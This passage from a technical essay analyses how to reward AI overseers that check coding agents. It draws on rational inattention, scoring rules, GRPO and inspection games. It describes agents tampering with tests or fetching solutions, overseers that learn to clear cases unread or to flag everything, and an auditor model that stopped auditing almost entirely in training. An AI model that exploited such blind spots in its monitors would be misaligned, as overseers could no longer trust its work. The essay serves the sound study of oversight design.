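The next table gives the results per 1,000 reviews, 50 of them with misconduct.

| $\lambda$ | Accuracy reward: caught | Accuracy reward: false flags | Misses count ten times: caught | Misses count ten times: false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 25.9 | 101.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 29.1 |
| 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.6 | 50.0 | 1.9 |
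| 0.2 | 43.6 | 0.3 | 50.0 | 0.3 |

The overseer whose misses count ten times investigates when $\lambda$ is below about 9.3, a limit 27 times the one under the accuracy reward. Part of this difference comes from higher stakes. Matějka and McKay point out that multiplying all payoffs by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by it, so a principal could also get more investigation by raising the reward for right verdicts without changing $\lambda$. If the two losses keep their ratio of ten to one but are scaled to add up to 2, their total under the accuracy reward, the limit is about 1.7. The ratio alone therefore raises the limit about fivefold.

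### Which evidence goes unread

Wald's test takes the kind of observation as given and determines when to stop observing. In rational inattention the overseer also designs the check, so the theory predicts what the overseer will fail to notice. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the overseer with the accuracy reward chooses a check that detects 32% of misconduct and raises a false alarm in only 0.06% of clean reviews. In practice, it looks for blatant proof and lets the rest pass. If misses count ten times as much, then even at $\lambda = 1$ the overseer chooses a check that almost never misses and accepts false alarms in 3% of clean reviews.

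Matějka and McKay also prove that the decision-maker never gathers information to distinguish between results that lead to the same action. An overseer rewarded only for a verdict of "flag" or "clear" would therefore not find out how serious the misconduct was or whether the agent hid it, although the person who receives the flag may need to know. For the same reason, it would never investigate just to appear thorough.

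With more than two verdicts, the overseer may ignore a whole category. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) calls the actions that a decision-maker ever chooses the "consideration set". Suppose 4% of coding agents tamper with the tests, 1% fetch a ready-made solution, and the rest are clean. The overseer earns 1 for naming the right category. By the same logit rule, it looks for tampering once $\lambda$ is below 0.32, but for fetched solutions only once $\lambda$ is below 0.22. When $\lambda$ is between these values, the overseer clears nearly all the fetched solutions, however thoroughly it checks for tampering.

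Information that arrives before the investigation can make such gaps worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies a decision-maker who receives free advice and then decides what else to learn. With two possible states, the advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision. With three, the advice can lower it, because the decision-maker may become confident enough to skip an investigation that would have been valuable. With four, the advice can also draw attention away from the distinctions with the highest stakes. An overseer is in a similar position when it sees a cheap monitor's suspicion score before opening any files.

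### The link to sequential sampling

Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information*, show that making one check after another is closely related to choosing a signal all at once. Their decision-maker watches a noisy stream of evidence about two possible states and incurs a cost for every moment of watching. Any distribution of final beliefs that averages to the prior can result from some stopping rule, and the expected cost depends only on that distribution. A sequential search is therefore equivalent to a single choice of signal with a suitable cost assigned to each signal.

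If every moment costs the same, as in Wald's problem, the equivalent price is proportional to the expected increase in

$$L(x) = x \ln\frac{x}{1-x} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{x},$$

where $x$ is the believed probability of misconduct. The entropy cost corresponds to a stream whose price per moment is proportional to $x(1-x)$, so that watching costs less and less as the decision-maker becomes surer. Morris and Strack think this may suit mental processing but find it "less natural" for gathering physical evidence.

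Tool calls resemble physical evidence in that a test run uses the same computing power whatever the overseer already believes. The entropy cost of the same check changes with that belief. In the running case at $\lambda = 0.34$, it is 0.021 at the base rate, 0.082 after a first warning and 0.005 after a first clean result.

This matters most when misconduct is rare, because the entropy cost of a check is lowest when the overseer is already nearly sure that nothing is wrong. When the base rate falls from 5% to 1%, the highest unit cost at which an overseer with the accuracy reward still investigates falls by about a third under the entropy cost. Under Morris and Strack's cost, which assumes that every sample costs the same, it falls by more than three quarters, from 0.040 to 0.009. The break-even cost in the earlier plans of repeated checks fell similarly, from about 0.02 per check to 0.004.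 The entropy model therefore probably understates how much rarity discourages investigation.

### Other costs of information

The entropy cost also does not depend on how hard each fact is to find. With two verdicts, it implies that an overseer is equally likely to catch an agent that edited a test and left it that way and an agent that edited a test and then restored it, because the same verdict is right in both cases.

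Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested this implication on students. In one task, the students judged whether more or fewer than half of the balls on a screen were red, and the prediction failed because nearly equal numbers are harder to tell apart. In another, the right answer depended on which letter appeared most often in a grid, and the prediction was roughly correct. Logs and code can be difficult in both ways, but spotting a carefully hidden edit is more like comparing nearly equal numbers of balls.

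Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, propose a cost that allows for such differences. They require that two independent checks cost the sum of their separate costs, and that a check which works only half the time, and otherwise yields nothing, costs half as much. With a continuity condition and the requirement that equally informative checks cost the same, this determines the form of the cost. For two states it is

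$$C = \beta_{mc}\, D(m \,\|\, c) + \beta_{cm}\, D(c \,\|\, m).$$

Here $D(m\,\|\,c)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of misconduct that the check produces when there is misconduct, and $D(c\,\|\,m)$ is the average ratio in favour of no misconduct when the case is clean. The coefficients can differ, so showing that an agent cheated may be easier or harder than showing that it didn't. With more states, each pair of states has its own coefficients, and subtle cheating can be harder to tell from honest work than crude cheating. A check also costs the same whatever the overseer believes beforehand.

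Pomatto and colleagues distinguish the cost of producing information, such as a newspaper's reporting, from the reader's cost of processing it, which Sims had in mind. An overseer has both costs, since it runs tests and then reads the output. Their formula also has a weakness, because it assigns an infinite cost to conclusive proof. An overseer may find such proof with a single look at the workspace history, if it shows an edit to a forbidden file.

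Neither formula captures the fixed cost of a tool call. Barilla's model comes closer, because each update has a fixed cost plus a variable cost that depends on what the decision-maker learns. The fixed cost especially discourages small investigations. At $\lambda = 0.3$, for example, the overseer with the accuracy reward catches 16 of 50 cases, but its net gain is only about 0.001 per review, so a fixed cost of 0.001 per review would be enough to stop it from investigating.

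### Does any cost fit?

Nobody observes a neural network's cost of information, which depends on its training and habits as well as on the price of computing. Caplin and Dean (2015) showed in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* that even an unobserved cost cannot explain every behaviour. They gave two conditions that choices satisfy if and only if some information cost explains them.

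The first condition, from earlier work by Caplin and Martin, is that each action the decision-maker takes must be the best one given how often each state is true when they take it. An overseer rewarded for accuracy fails this condition if fewer than half of its flags are correct. The second is that swapping information between decision problems could not raise the total payoff before attention costs. If the two states are equally likely and the problems differ only in the reward for a right verdict, then this condition requires that accuracy not fall as the reward rises. Neither condition limits how attention changes with the base rate, because the general theory allows the cost of attention to depend on the base rate.

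Dean and Neligh applied the test to 52 people who had to tell whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, with no time limit. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest, and 81% of participants did not significantly violate either condition. But participants mostly responded less to rewards than the entropy cost predicts. In another experiment, with 54 people, Dean and Neligh raised the prior probability of one state in steps. When it was 75%, 27% of the people predicted to stop looking always chose the likelier answer, compared with 7% of those predicted to keep looking. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most people who were predicted to stop looking did not.

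A developer could run a similar test by training copies of an overseer with different rewards for right verdicts and comparing their rulings on cases with known answers. Economists also have methods for estimating $\lambda$ itself. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) recovers it from observed choices, and *Estimation of Rational Inattention--Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) develops a maximum-likelihood method.

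No study appears to have fitted such a model to the behaviour of tool-using language models. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) uses a mutual-information cost to design messages between language models, but does not estimate one from their behaviour. Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, note that the formula a transformer uses to weight the words in its input has the same form as the logit rule, but this similarity does not provide an estimate of how much evidence a model will gather before giving a verdict. The values of $\lambda$ used here are therefore illustrative, and it is not known where a trained overseer would fall in the table.

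## Paying for effort that cannot be observed

Nobody has measured how much a trained overseer gives up by making an effort, but the principal can still choose a reward that makes effort more worthwhile. Economists have studied this problem, which they call delegated expertise, since the 1980s. A principal pays an expert for a report on something unknown and learns the truth later, but never sees how hard the expert worked. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Buying Opinions*, trace the literature to Lambert (1986), Demski and Sappington (1987) and Osband (1989). In Zermeño (2011), the expert also makes the decision, as an overseer does when its flag stops an agent without human review.

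### Honest reports and worthwhile effort

The principal wants the expert to investigate and then report what it believes. A reward can achieve honest reporting without motivating the expert to investigate. An expert paid a flat fee, for example, has no reason to lie, but also has no reason to investigate.

Some rewards fail even to encourage honest reporting. Keppo and Li (2025), in *Three Tiers and Thresholds*, describe a junior analyst at an investment firm who examines a deal and recommends investing or passing. If the firm pays a bonus only when the analyst recommends a deal that then does well, an analyst who has found bad news will recommend the deal anyway, since passing never earns the bonus. An overseer that earned a reward for confirmed flags and lost nothing for false ones would likewise raise a flag in every review.

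A scoring rule $S(r, \theta)$ gives a score to a reported probability $r$ once the truth $\theta$ is known, with $\theta = 1$ for misconduct and $\theta = 0$ for a clean case. The rule is *proper* if an expert with belief $q$ can never expect more from any other report than from $q$ itself:

$$q\,S(q,1) + (1-q)\,S(q,0) \;\ge\; q\,S(r,1) + (1-q)\,S(r,0) \quad \text{for every } r.$$

Let $u(q)$ be the left side, the expected score of an honest expert. A classic result of McCarthy and Savage is that a rule is proper exactly when $u$ is convex and the scores lie on its tangent lines:

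$$S(r,\theta) = u(r) + u'(r)(\theta - r).$$

At a kink, any line that touches $u$ from below will do. Every convex function therefore gives a proper rule, and there are a great many of them. They all make honesty optimal, but they differ in what they pay for effort. If a check moves the belief from $p$ to $p'$, its value to an honest expert is

$$\mathbb{E}[u(p')] - u(p).$$

This is never negative, because $u$ is convex. It is zero if $u$ is a straight line over the range of beliefs that the check can produce, and large if $u$ bends sharply near the prior. Under the accuracy reward, $u(q)$ is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, which is straight from 0 to 50% and bends at 50%. In the running case, one check moves the belief from 5% to either 1.2% or 30%, both below the bend.

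### The strongest reward for one check

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, look for the proper rule under which effort gains the most. Their expert either makes one fixed investigation or makes none. The principal knows the prior $p$, and every score must lie between 0 and 1, because otherwise the principal could strengthen any incentive just by multiplying the scores. They prove that the best $u$ is V-shaped, with its tip at the prior, and that it makes the investigation worth

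$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(p' - p,\, 0)]}{\max(p,\, 1-p)}.$$

To build the rule, the principal needs to know the prior but not how good the expert's evidence is. Li and colleagues add that the principal can estimate the prior from samples with a negligible loss of incentive.

The V-shaped rule doesn't need a reported probability. In *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023), when the base rate $p$ is at most one half, a right flag earns 1, a right "clear" earns $p/(1-p)$, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. An expert who hasn't looked expects the same reward from either verdict, which keeps the reward for ignorance low. At a base rate of 50%, a right "clear" also earns 1, so the rule is the same as the accuracy reward. For a single check, accuracy is therefore the best possible reward when half the cases contain misconduct, and it falls short only when misconduct is rarer.

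At a base rate of 5%, a correct "flag" earns 1 and a correct "clear" earns 1/19. Over 1,000 reviews, flagging everything earns 50, and so does clearing everything (950/19). An overseer that makes one check and follows the result gets 40 flags and 855 clears right, earning 40 + 855/19 = 85. The check therefore adds 35 per 1,000 reviews, or 0.035 per review.

The quadratic score is $1 - (\theta - r)^2$, and an honest report of $q$ earns $1 - q(1-q)$ on average. Without a check, this is 1 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.9525. A check gives a warning with probability 0.135 and a clean result with probability 0.865, so the average becomes

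$$1 - (0.135 \times 0.296 \times 0.704 + 0.865 \times 0.0116 \times 0.988) \approx 0.9620,$$

a gain of about 0.0095. The table adds the principal's own losses from the earlier example, with a miss as bad as ten false flags, rescaled so that a miss scores 0 and a right verdict 1.

| Reward, scaled from 0 to 1 | Without a check | With one check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0 |
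| Quadratic score | 0.9525 | 0.9620 | 0.0095 |
| Principal's losses, ten to one | 0.950 | 0.9805 | 0.0305 |
| V-shaped, tip at 5% | 0.050 | 0.085 | 0.035 |

If each check lowered the reward by 0.02, an overseer deciding whether to make a single check would do so only under the last two rewards.

The V-shaped reward gives the strongest incentive to investigate, but it makes the overseer flag too readily. Under this reward, flagging is the better verdict whenever the probability of misconduct is above 5%, while this principal wants a flag only above 9%. After one warning and one clean result, the probability is 8.6%, so the overseer would flag a case that the principal wants cleared. A reward based on the principal's own losses provides 87% as much incentive and sets the threshold at 9%. The V-shaped reward is worth its extra false flags mainly if something other than the price of computing,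 such as a habit of stopping early, keeps the overseer from investigating.

Asking for a probability and letting the principal set the threshold may avoid this conflict, but only if the overseer reports honestly. Under the V-shaped rule, every report above 5% earns the same reward, so the overseer has no reason to report 8.6% rather than 80%. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a very small amount of a strictly proper rule, such as the quadratic score, makes the honest report better than any other and barely changes the incentive for effort.

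The quadratic score works without knowing the base rate, but its reward for effort can be very small. Li and colleagues prove that when the best rule makes the investigation worth $v$, the quadratic score may make it worth as little as $v^2$, and that no single rule can guarantee more than a constant multiple of $v^2$ across all priors. The gap widens as misconduct becomes rarer. At a base rate of 1%, the check in the running case is worth 0.007 under a V-shaped rule with its tip at 1%, but only 0.0005 under the quadratic score.

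An overseer often has to answer several questions at once, such as whether the agent edited the tests, fetched a ready-made solution or lied in its report. Averaging a separate score for each question weakens the incentive to investigate. If there are $n$ questions and the investigation settles each with probability $1/n$, the gain from effort under the average shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Li and colleagues let the expert choose, after investigating, the one question on which it will be scored, and the gain no longer shrinks. But their expert learns about all the questions through one act of effort. An overseer that can investigate the questions separately might look into only the easiest one.

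### Many samples and partial knowledge

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, let the expert decide how much evidence to gather. The expert must predict tomorrow's flip of a coin whose bias is initially equally likely to take any value, and can flip the coin today as often as it likes at a cost of $c$ per flip. For each scoring rule, they define an "incentivization index" that measures the expert's expected error when $c$ is small. A rule with a lower index than another produces smaller expected errors at every sufficiently small $c$. They also find the rule with the lowest index.

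The best scoring rule depends on which errors the principal cares about. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), compares common rules. If the expert gave probability $x$ to the outcome that occurred, the score $-\sqrt{(1-x)/x}$ is close to the best for average absolute or squared error. The logarithmic score does well for the fourth power of the error, and the quadratic score only for very high powers such as the sixteenth. A principal who cares about ordinary average error should therefore punish confident mistakes harshly. The result covers only rules that treat both outcomes alike, and it assumes a uniform prior, so it fits an overseer estimating how often a new agent misbehaves better than one ruling on a single run with a 5% base rate.

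Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, consider a principal who knows only a list of checks that the expert might be able to make. They choose the rule whose gain is largest for the least favourable check on the list. With one check, $u$ is again V-shaped. With finitely many, $u$ consists of several straight pieces, and an efficient algorithm can compute it. As the expert takes more samples, each moves the expert's belief less, so the best rule has to reward small movements at any belief. Chen and Yu prove that the quadratic score is then the best smooth rule, because it bends equally everywhere. For experts who learn from coin flips, the logarithmic score is best.

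Chen and Yu limit only the expected score of an honest expert, so individual scores can be far below zero. For the running case, their V-shaped rule gives 1 for a right verdict, −1/19 for a false flag and −19 for a miss, and a check is worth 0.70. That is twenty times the 0.035 in the table only because the scores span a range of 20 instead of 1. The ratio between the two errors is the same.

### When effort unfolds over time

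A V-shaped reward with a fixed tip works best for one belief, but the overseer's belief changes with every check. In the running example, the probability of misconduct after a warning is 30%. A second check can lower it only to 8.6%, which is still above the tip at 5%, so the overseer would flag either way and the second check is worth nothing on its own. A plan to clear after two clean results is worth 0.018. The same second check is worth 0.167 under the accuracy reward, and would be worth 0.207 under a V-shaped reward with its tip moved to 30%. The V-shaped reward with its tip at 5% therefore mainly motivates the first check, while the accuracy reward mainly motivates the second.

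Li and Libgober study this tension in a model of due diligence, in which an analyst checks a company's accounts for red flags before an investment. Each period of work costs $c$ and may produce one informative finding, after which there is nothing more to learn. Until something turns up, the analyst's belief drifts towards one answer. A *static* contract is a scoring rule applied to one report at the end. A *dynamic* contract can also change the available rewards over time, so that early and late reports earn different amounts.

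They prove that a static scoring rule can induce as much effort as any dynamic contract in three cases: when finding nothing is uninformative, when any finding settles the question, and when only one kind of finding can occur. A scoring rule is therefore enough for an overseer that looks only for conclusive proof, such as an edit to a forbidden file.

But every static rule induces strictly less effort than the best dynamic contract under another set of conditions: findings can point either way and are never conclusive, the belief drifts slowly, the prior is below one half, and the analyst has enough time and incentive to keep working. In a numerical example with ten periods and a prior of two thirds, a dynamic contract can keep the analyst working to the end at any cost per period up to 0.049 of the maximum reward, while the best static rule can do so only up to about 0.041. With two periods,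 the best static rule does as well as the dynamic contract.

The contract that Li and Libgober use in their proof moves the tip of the V along with the belief of an analyst who has found nothing. The reward for correctly predicting the rarer outcome stays at 1, while the reward for correctly predicting the other outcome falls over time. In the running case, a correct "clear" would earn 0.053 before any check and 0.012 after one clean result. Rising rewards would not work, because the analyst could sit idle and report late. A static rule can't reproduce the falling reward, because an analyst who had worked for a long time would choose the higher reward meant for an early report.

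The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the running case, because the overseer there can keep checking after a warning, but the conflict between early and late incentives is the same. A plain time discount doesn't resolve this conflict, because it lowers the reward for every right verdict, which makes stopping more attractive.

### From contracts to training

Two obstacles in the economic theory disappear when the expert is a model. A human expert can refuse the job or quit, and the principal usually cannot impose large fines. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that without a limit on fines, a principal can get a risk-neutral expert to acquire any information it wants and report it honestly, while paying no more than the cost of the work and the expert's outside option. A model has no outside option, and the principal can give it a reward of −19 as easily as a reward of 1. So in principle, for any amount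 of investigation the principal wants, some reward scheme would produce it, as long as the principal can compare the verdict with the truth.

The principal of an AI overseer also sees more than the theory assumes, because the log records every tool call. But rewarding tool calls would encourage the overseer to run searches just to look diligent, and the log doesn't show how carefully the overseer read the results. The principal still has to reward that care through the verdict.

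Much of the theory also assumes that the expert cares only about its average reward. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows that a risk-averse expert may misreport. Suppose an analyst believes that a project will succeed with probability 75%, and the quadratic score pays up to 100. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 50% earns 75 either way, so a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers it. Liu and Saona derive the best reward for a known degree of risk aversion, which again changes slope at the prior. Apart from special payments for reports of complete certainty, the only rules that are proper at every degree of risk aversion either ignore the report or pay the accuracy reward, a fixed bonus when the outcome reported as more likely occurs.

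GRPO distorts scores even without risk aversion. Reinforcement learning aims at the average reward, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each case. Suppose the true probability of misconduct is 5% and an overseer's attempts report either 4% or 6%. Under the quadratic score, 4% earns 0.002 more than 6% in a clean case, and 6% earns 0.038 more than 4% in a case with misconduct. The second difference is 19 times as large, but clean cases are 19 times as common, so the two pressures balance at the honest report. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The report then moves towards zero, because 19 cases in 20 push it down.

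The same division cancels the effect of the V-shaped reward. All attempts at a case share the same truth, so their rewards are 1 or 0 if there was misconduct and 1/19 or 0 if there was not. After division, the advantages are exactly those of the accuracy reward. The division also cancels any other pair of weights for misses and false flags, including the principal's own. A penalty on checks makes matters worse, because a penalty of 0.01 is 1% of a reward of 1 but about a fifth of a reward of 1/19. A principal who wants unequal weights therefore has to use a version of GRPO without the division or change the mix of cases. Showing the overseer equal numbers of clean and dishonest runs under an accuracy reward gives the two errors the same relative weights as the V-shaped reward does when 5% of runs are dishonest, with the same tendency to flag too much.

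If the weights survive, they can help both the learner and the ideal overseer. The accuracy reward teaches the learner to ignore a first warning before it can discover a longer plan. Under the V-shaped reward, flagging after a warning earns 0.296 on average and clearing earns 0.037, so even a one-check plan is worthwhile.

The theory depends most heavily on correct labels, and even a few wrong ones matter when misconduct is rare. Suppose that 2% of misconduct cases are labeled clean and 2% of clean cases are labeled misconduct. Then 6.8% of reviews carry a misconduct label, and under the V-shaped reward with its tip at 5%, flagging everything earns more than clearing everything. One check is worth only 0.017, half its former value. Moving the tip to 6.8% brings the value back to 0.034, so random errors do little harm if the principal sets the tip at the rate of misconduct in the labels. Errors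 that depend on how well the agent hid its misconduct are more damaging. If the people who made the labels missed the subtle cases, an overseer that finds one will lose reward for it, and changing the shape of the reward can't correct that.

### When only flagged cases have labels

In deployment, a human may examine every flagged run and none of the cleared ones. The overseer learns different behavior from this data depending on how the principal scores an unverified "clear". If it counts as right, an overseer that clears everything gets a perfect score. If it earns nothing and a false flag also earns nothing, the overseer flags everything, like the analyst who recommends every deal.

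A small fixed reward for clearing avoids both results. If a confirmed flag earns 1, a false flag 0 and every "clear" 0.05, right or wrong, an overseer that doesn't check expects 0.05 from either verdict. If it makes one check and follows the result, 1,000 reviews earn 40 + 865 × 0.05 = 83.25, or about 0.083 per review. The check therefore adds 0.033 per review, nearly the full 0.035, without anyone verifying the cleared cases.

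The fixed reward has to match the base rate of misconduct, which the principal cannot learn from flagged cases alone. If misconduct rose to 20%, its probability would still be 5.3% after a clean result, so the overseer would flag everything without checking. If misconduct fell to 1%, the check would be worth less than 0.003. The principal would also never learn how much misconduct the overseer misses.

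Keppo and Li's firm has better information, because it often sees how a declined deal turned out, for example when a competitor invests. It can then reward the analyst both for recommending good deals and for passing on bad ones. Keppo and Li prove that an optimal contract can use just two levels of bonus, with no bonus for the remaining outcomes, and that the firm loses negligible profit if it does without the information on declined deals. The firm may also accept less accurate advice to save on bonuses. That motive is absent when the reward is only a number in training.

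A principal that never observes the truth can tie the reward to its own later decision. Whitmeyer and Zhang give the example of baseball scouts, who receive a bonus if a player they recommended makes the team. The equivalent for an overseer is a reward whenever a human reviewer upholds its flag. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that under such contracts the principal can no longer induce every kind of learning, and that its own decisions may become distorted. An AI overseer might also learn to write persuasive flags, since it is rewarded when the reviewer agrees.

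Verifying a random sample of cleared cases removes most of these problems. If the principal verifies one in twenty and multiplies the reward in those cases by twenty, the expected reward is the same as with complete labels. Under the V-shaped rule, a verified correct "clear" would earn 20/19, slightly more than a correct flag. The sample also lets the principal estimate the miss rate, but slowly. After one check per review, only about one cleared case in 86 contains misconduct, so the principal would find roughly one miss for every 2,000 reviews.

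## Inspection games, where misconduct responds to oversight

The running case holds the base rate of misconduct at 5%, which is reasonable if the agents under review never learn what the overseer caught. But the rate will change if a developer trains an agent against the overseer, so that each flag lowers the agent's reward. Good investigation then makes misconduct a losing strategy for the agent, and misconduct becomes rare. Once it is rare enough, an overseer rewarded for right verdicts does best to clear every case unread. If training then erodes the overseer's checking, misconduct again raises the agent's reward. Game theorists call this kind of situation an inspection game, and Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, trace its study to work on arms control in the 1960s.

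### The classical game

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) uses a version of the game in which one player decides whether to commit a violation and the other decides whether to inspect. A violator gains $g$ but, if inspected, also receives a penalty $f$, which is larger than $g$. The inspector loses $k$ by inspecting and gains $r$, which is larger than $k$, if the inspection finds a violation.

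No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, nobody violates, and inspecting is then a waste. If the inspector never inspects, everybody violates, and inspecting then pays. The only equilibrium is mixed, which means that each player randomises at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. If $x$ is the share of violators and $y$ the probability of inspection, the inspector is indifferent when $xr = k$, and a potential violator is indifferent when $yf = g$. So

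$$x^* = \frac{k}{r}, \qquad y^* = \frac{g}{f}.$$

The violation rate therefore depends only on the inspector's payoffs. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate but does not change the violation rate.

The running case also has a break-even rate. At a cost of 0.02 per check, the two-check plan breaks even under the accuracy reward when the base rate of misconduct is 5.0%. An overseer that had only this plan would stop checking whenever misconduct fell below 5.0%, so it could not hold misconduct below that rate. If the reward penalized a miss ten times as heavily as a false flag, the plan would break even at 0.5%.

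### A solver and an auditor

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the game to two language models in training. A solver answers a prompt, either properly or with misconduct, such as giving a persuasive but wrong answer. An auditor then decides whether to audit the answer. In the basic model, an audit always reveals the truth.

| Payoff | When it applies | Value in the example |
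|---|---|---|
| $r_A - r_M$, the penalty gap | What the solver loses if an audit finds misconduct | 1, later 4 |
| $\Omega$ | The solver's gain from misconduct, caught or not | 0.5 |
| $r_{\text{catch}}$ | The auditor's reward for catching misconduct | 1 |
| $r_{\text{fp}}$ | The auditor's loss from auditing a proper answer | 0.5 |
| $r_{\text{audit}}$ | The auditor's cost for any audit | 0.1 |

A solver that behaves gets $r_A$ whether or not the auditor looks. Misconduct gets it $r_A + \Omega - y(r_A - r_M)$ on average, where $y$ is the probability of an audit. The two are equal when

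$$y^* = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}.$$

An auditor that stays idle gets nothing. If a share $x$ of answers involves misconduct, an audit earns $x\,r_{\text{catch}} - (1-x)\,r_{\text{fp}} - r_{\text{audit}}$ on average, which is zero when

$$x^* = \frac{r_{\text{fp}} + r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}.$$

In the example, $x^* = 0.6/1.5$, so 40% of answers involve misconduct. With a penalty gap of 1, the auditor audits half of all answers. Raising the gap to 4 cuts auditing to 12.5% and leaves misconduct at 40%. Undetected misconduct rises from 20% of all answers to 35%, so the harsher penalty hurts a principal that cares mainly about misses.

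To reduce misconduct, the principal has to change the auditor's payoffs. Removing the loss from auditing proper answers lowers misconduct to 10%. Raising the catch reward also works, but the reward has to grow almost in inverse proportion to the target misconduct rate. A rate of 5% requires a reward of 11.5, and a rate of 1% requires 59.5.

Agarwal and colleagues also consider audits that can err. If an audit condemns 80% of misconduct and 10% of proper answers, like the single check in the running case, the auditor has to audit 71% of answers instead of 50% to deter the solver at a penalty gap of 1. Errors can also create a stable equilibrium in which the solver always behaves and the auditor always audits, earning its reward entirely from wrongly condemned answers. In the example, this happens when the catch reward exceeds 5.5 and the penalty gap is large enough to deter the solver.

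### Why the game keeps moving

Suppose the solver always misbehaves and the overseer never audits. An audit would then raise the overseer's reward by 0.9, so training increases auditing. Once audits are frequent enough, misconduct lowers the solver's reward, and the solver learns to behave. Each audit now lowers the overseer's reward by 0.6, so auditing declines until misconduct raises the solver's reward again. At the mixed equilibrium, neither model can increase its reward by changing its own behavior, but training doesn't return them to it after a disturbance.

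Ishikawa and Fontanari model players who copy more successful peers. In very large populations, the rates of violation and inspection cycle around the equilibrium forever, and their averages over a cycle equal the equilibrium values. The size of the swings depends on the penalty. With the example's payoffs, if both sides adapt at the same speed and start with misconduct in half of the answers and audits of half, a penalty gap of 1 makes misconduct swing between 31% and 50%. With a gap of 4, it swings between 2% and 92%, although the average is still 40%.

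In small populations, chance ends the cycle, because once nobody uses a strategy, nobody can copy it. In simulations with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, very high penalties usually eliminated crime, because the cycle brings crime close to zero. When there are very few inspectors, the outcome depends on the starting point. If crime begins below $k/r$, inspection tends to die out first, and crime then takes over completely.

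GRPO has a similar weakness, since it can reinforce only behavior that appears in at least one sampled attempt. An overseer that stopped checking while there was little misconduct may therefore not start again when misconduct returns. A language model can rediscover a form of cheating that training had eliminated, so the hopeful result about high penalties is less likely to carry over than the warning about inspection.

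### Training a coding model with its auditor

Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea on programming tasks, using one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as the solver and another as the auditor. The solver writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor reads the task and the program, then either writes one test meant to expose a bug or abstains. In each round, the solver trains for 75 GRPO steps with the auditor frozen, then the auditor trains for 75 steps with the solver frozen. They ran each method once, for 80 rounds.

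A controller could change the rewards between rounds by choosing among eight sets, some of which favoured auditing or abstention. It chose using Thompson sampling, a method that favours options with good past results but keeps trying uncertain ones. After each round, it scored the result on the principal's own scale: 1 for a correct program without a false alarm, 0.5 for a caught bug, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an uncaught bug.

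One of the three baselines trained only the solver, for the same total number of steps. The other two trained both models under fixed rewards. One used simple rewards of 0 or 1, and the other used the "default" set from the controller's list. The main measure was the hallucination rate, the share of all outputs in which the solver submitted a wrong program instead of abstaining.

| Method | Hallucination rate on held-out tasks after training |
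|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed 0-or-1 rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver only | 62.2% |

The rate began at 61.9%, so only the changing rewards made a large difference. They brought the rate 52% below that of the best baseline. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, the rate was 56.8% with the changing rewards and 84.0% with the fixed 0-or-1 rewards, a reduction of 32%.

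Much of the gain came from abstaining. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards solved fewer tasks overall than the one trained with fixed 0-or-1 rewards. Its abstentions were selective, at least on tasks like those in training. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer, it failed on 86% of the tasks it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all tasks. But a solver can also lower its hallucination rate by abstaining on almost everything. In a variant of solver-only training that gave a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, the solver abstained on 97.5% of the held-out tasks and on every LiveCodeBench task. The main solver-only baseline gave no reward for abstaining, and its solver did not abstain on nearly everything.

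It is less clear that *adaptive* choice of rewards was responsible, and variety in the rewards may have mattered more. Over the 80 rounds, the controller used each of the eight sets between 8 and 11 times, much as a random rotation would, and none of the baselines was a random rotation. Its final estimates of the eight sets were also nearly equal.

The most relevant result for oversight is that under the fixed default rewards, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the incentive problem in their theory, in which auditing is no longer worthwhile once correct programs become common. But about 60% of the solver's outputs on held-out tasks were still wrong programs, so bugs were common. The penalties may be a simpler explanation. A caught bug earned 1, while a false alarm lost 1 and an invalid test lost 2. If more than a third of its tests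 were invalid, the auditor would lose reward by writing them even if every valid test caught a bug. The run shows that an auditor can learn to stop looking for bugs, but it is weak evidence that the auditor stopped because bugs were rare.

Training the auditor longer also brought little improvement. When Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of the successful run, the average result kept improving with later solvers but peaked with the auditor from round 22.

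An "audit" in this work is a yes-or-no decision. In the theory, the auditor decides whether to trigger a procedure that settles the matter, and in the experiment it writes one test or none. The results therefore bear on whether an overseer opens an investigation at all, but they don't measure how long an overseer with tools would keep investigating.

### Making inspection credible

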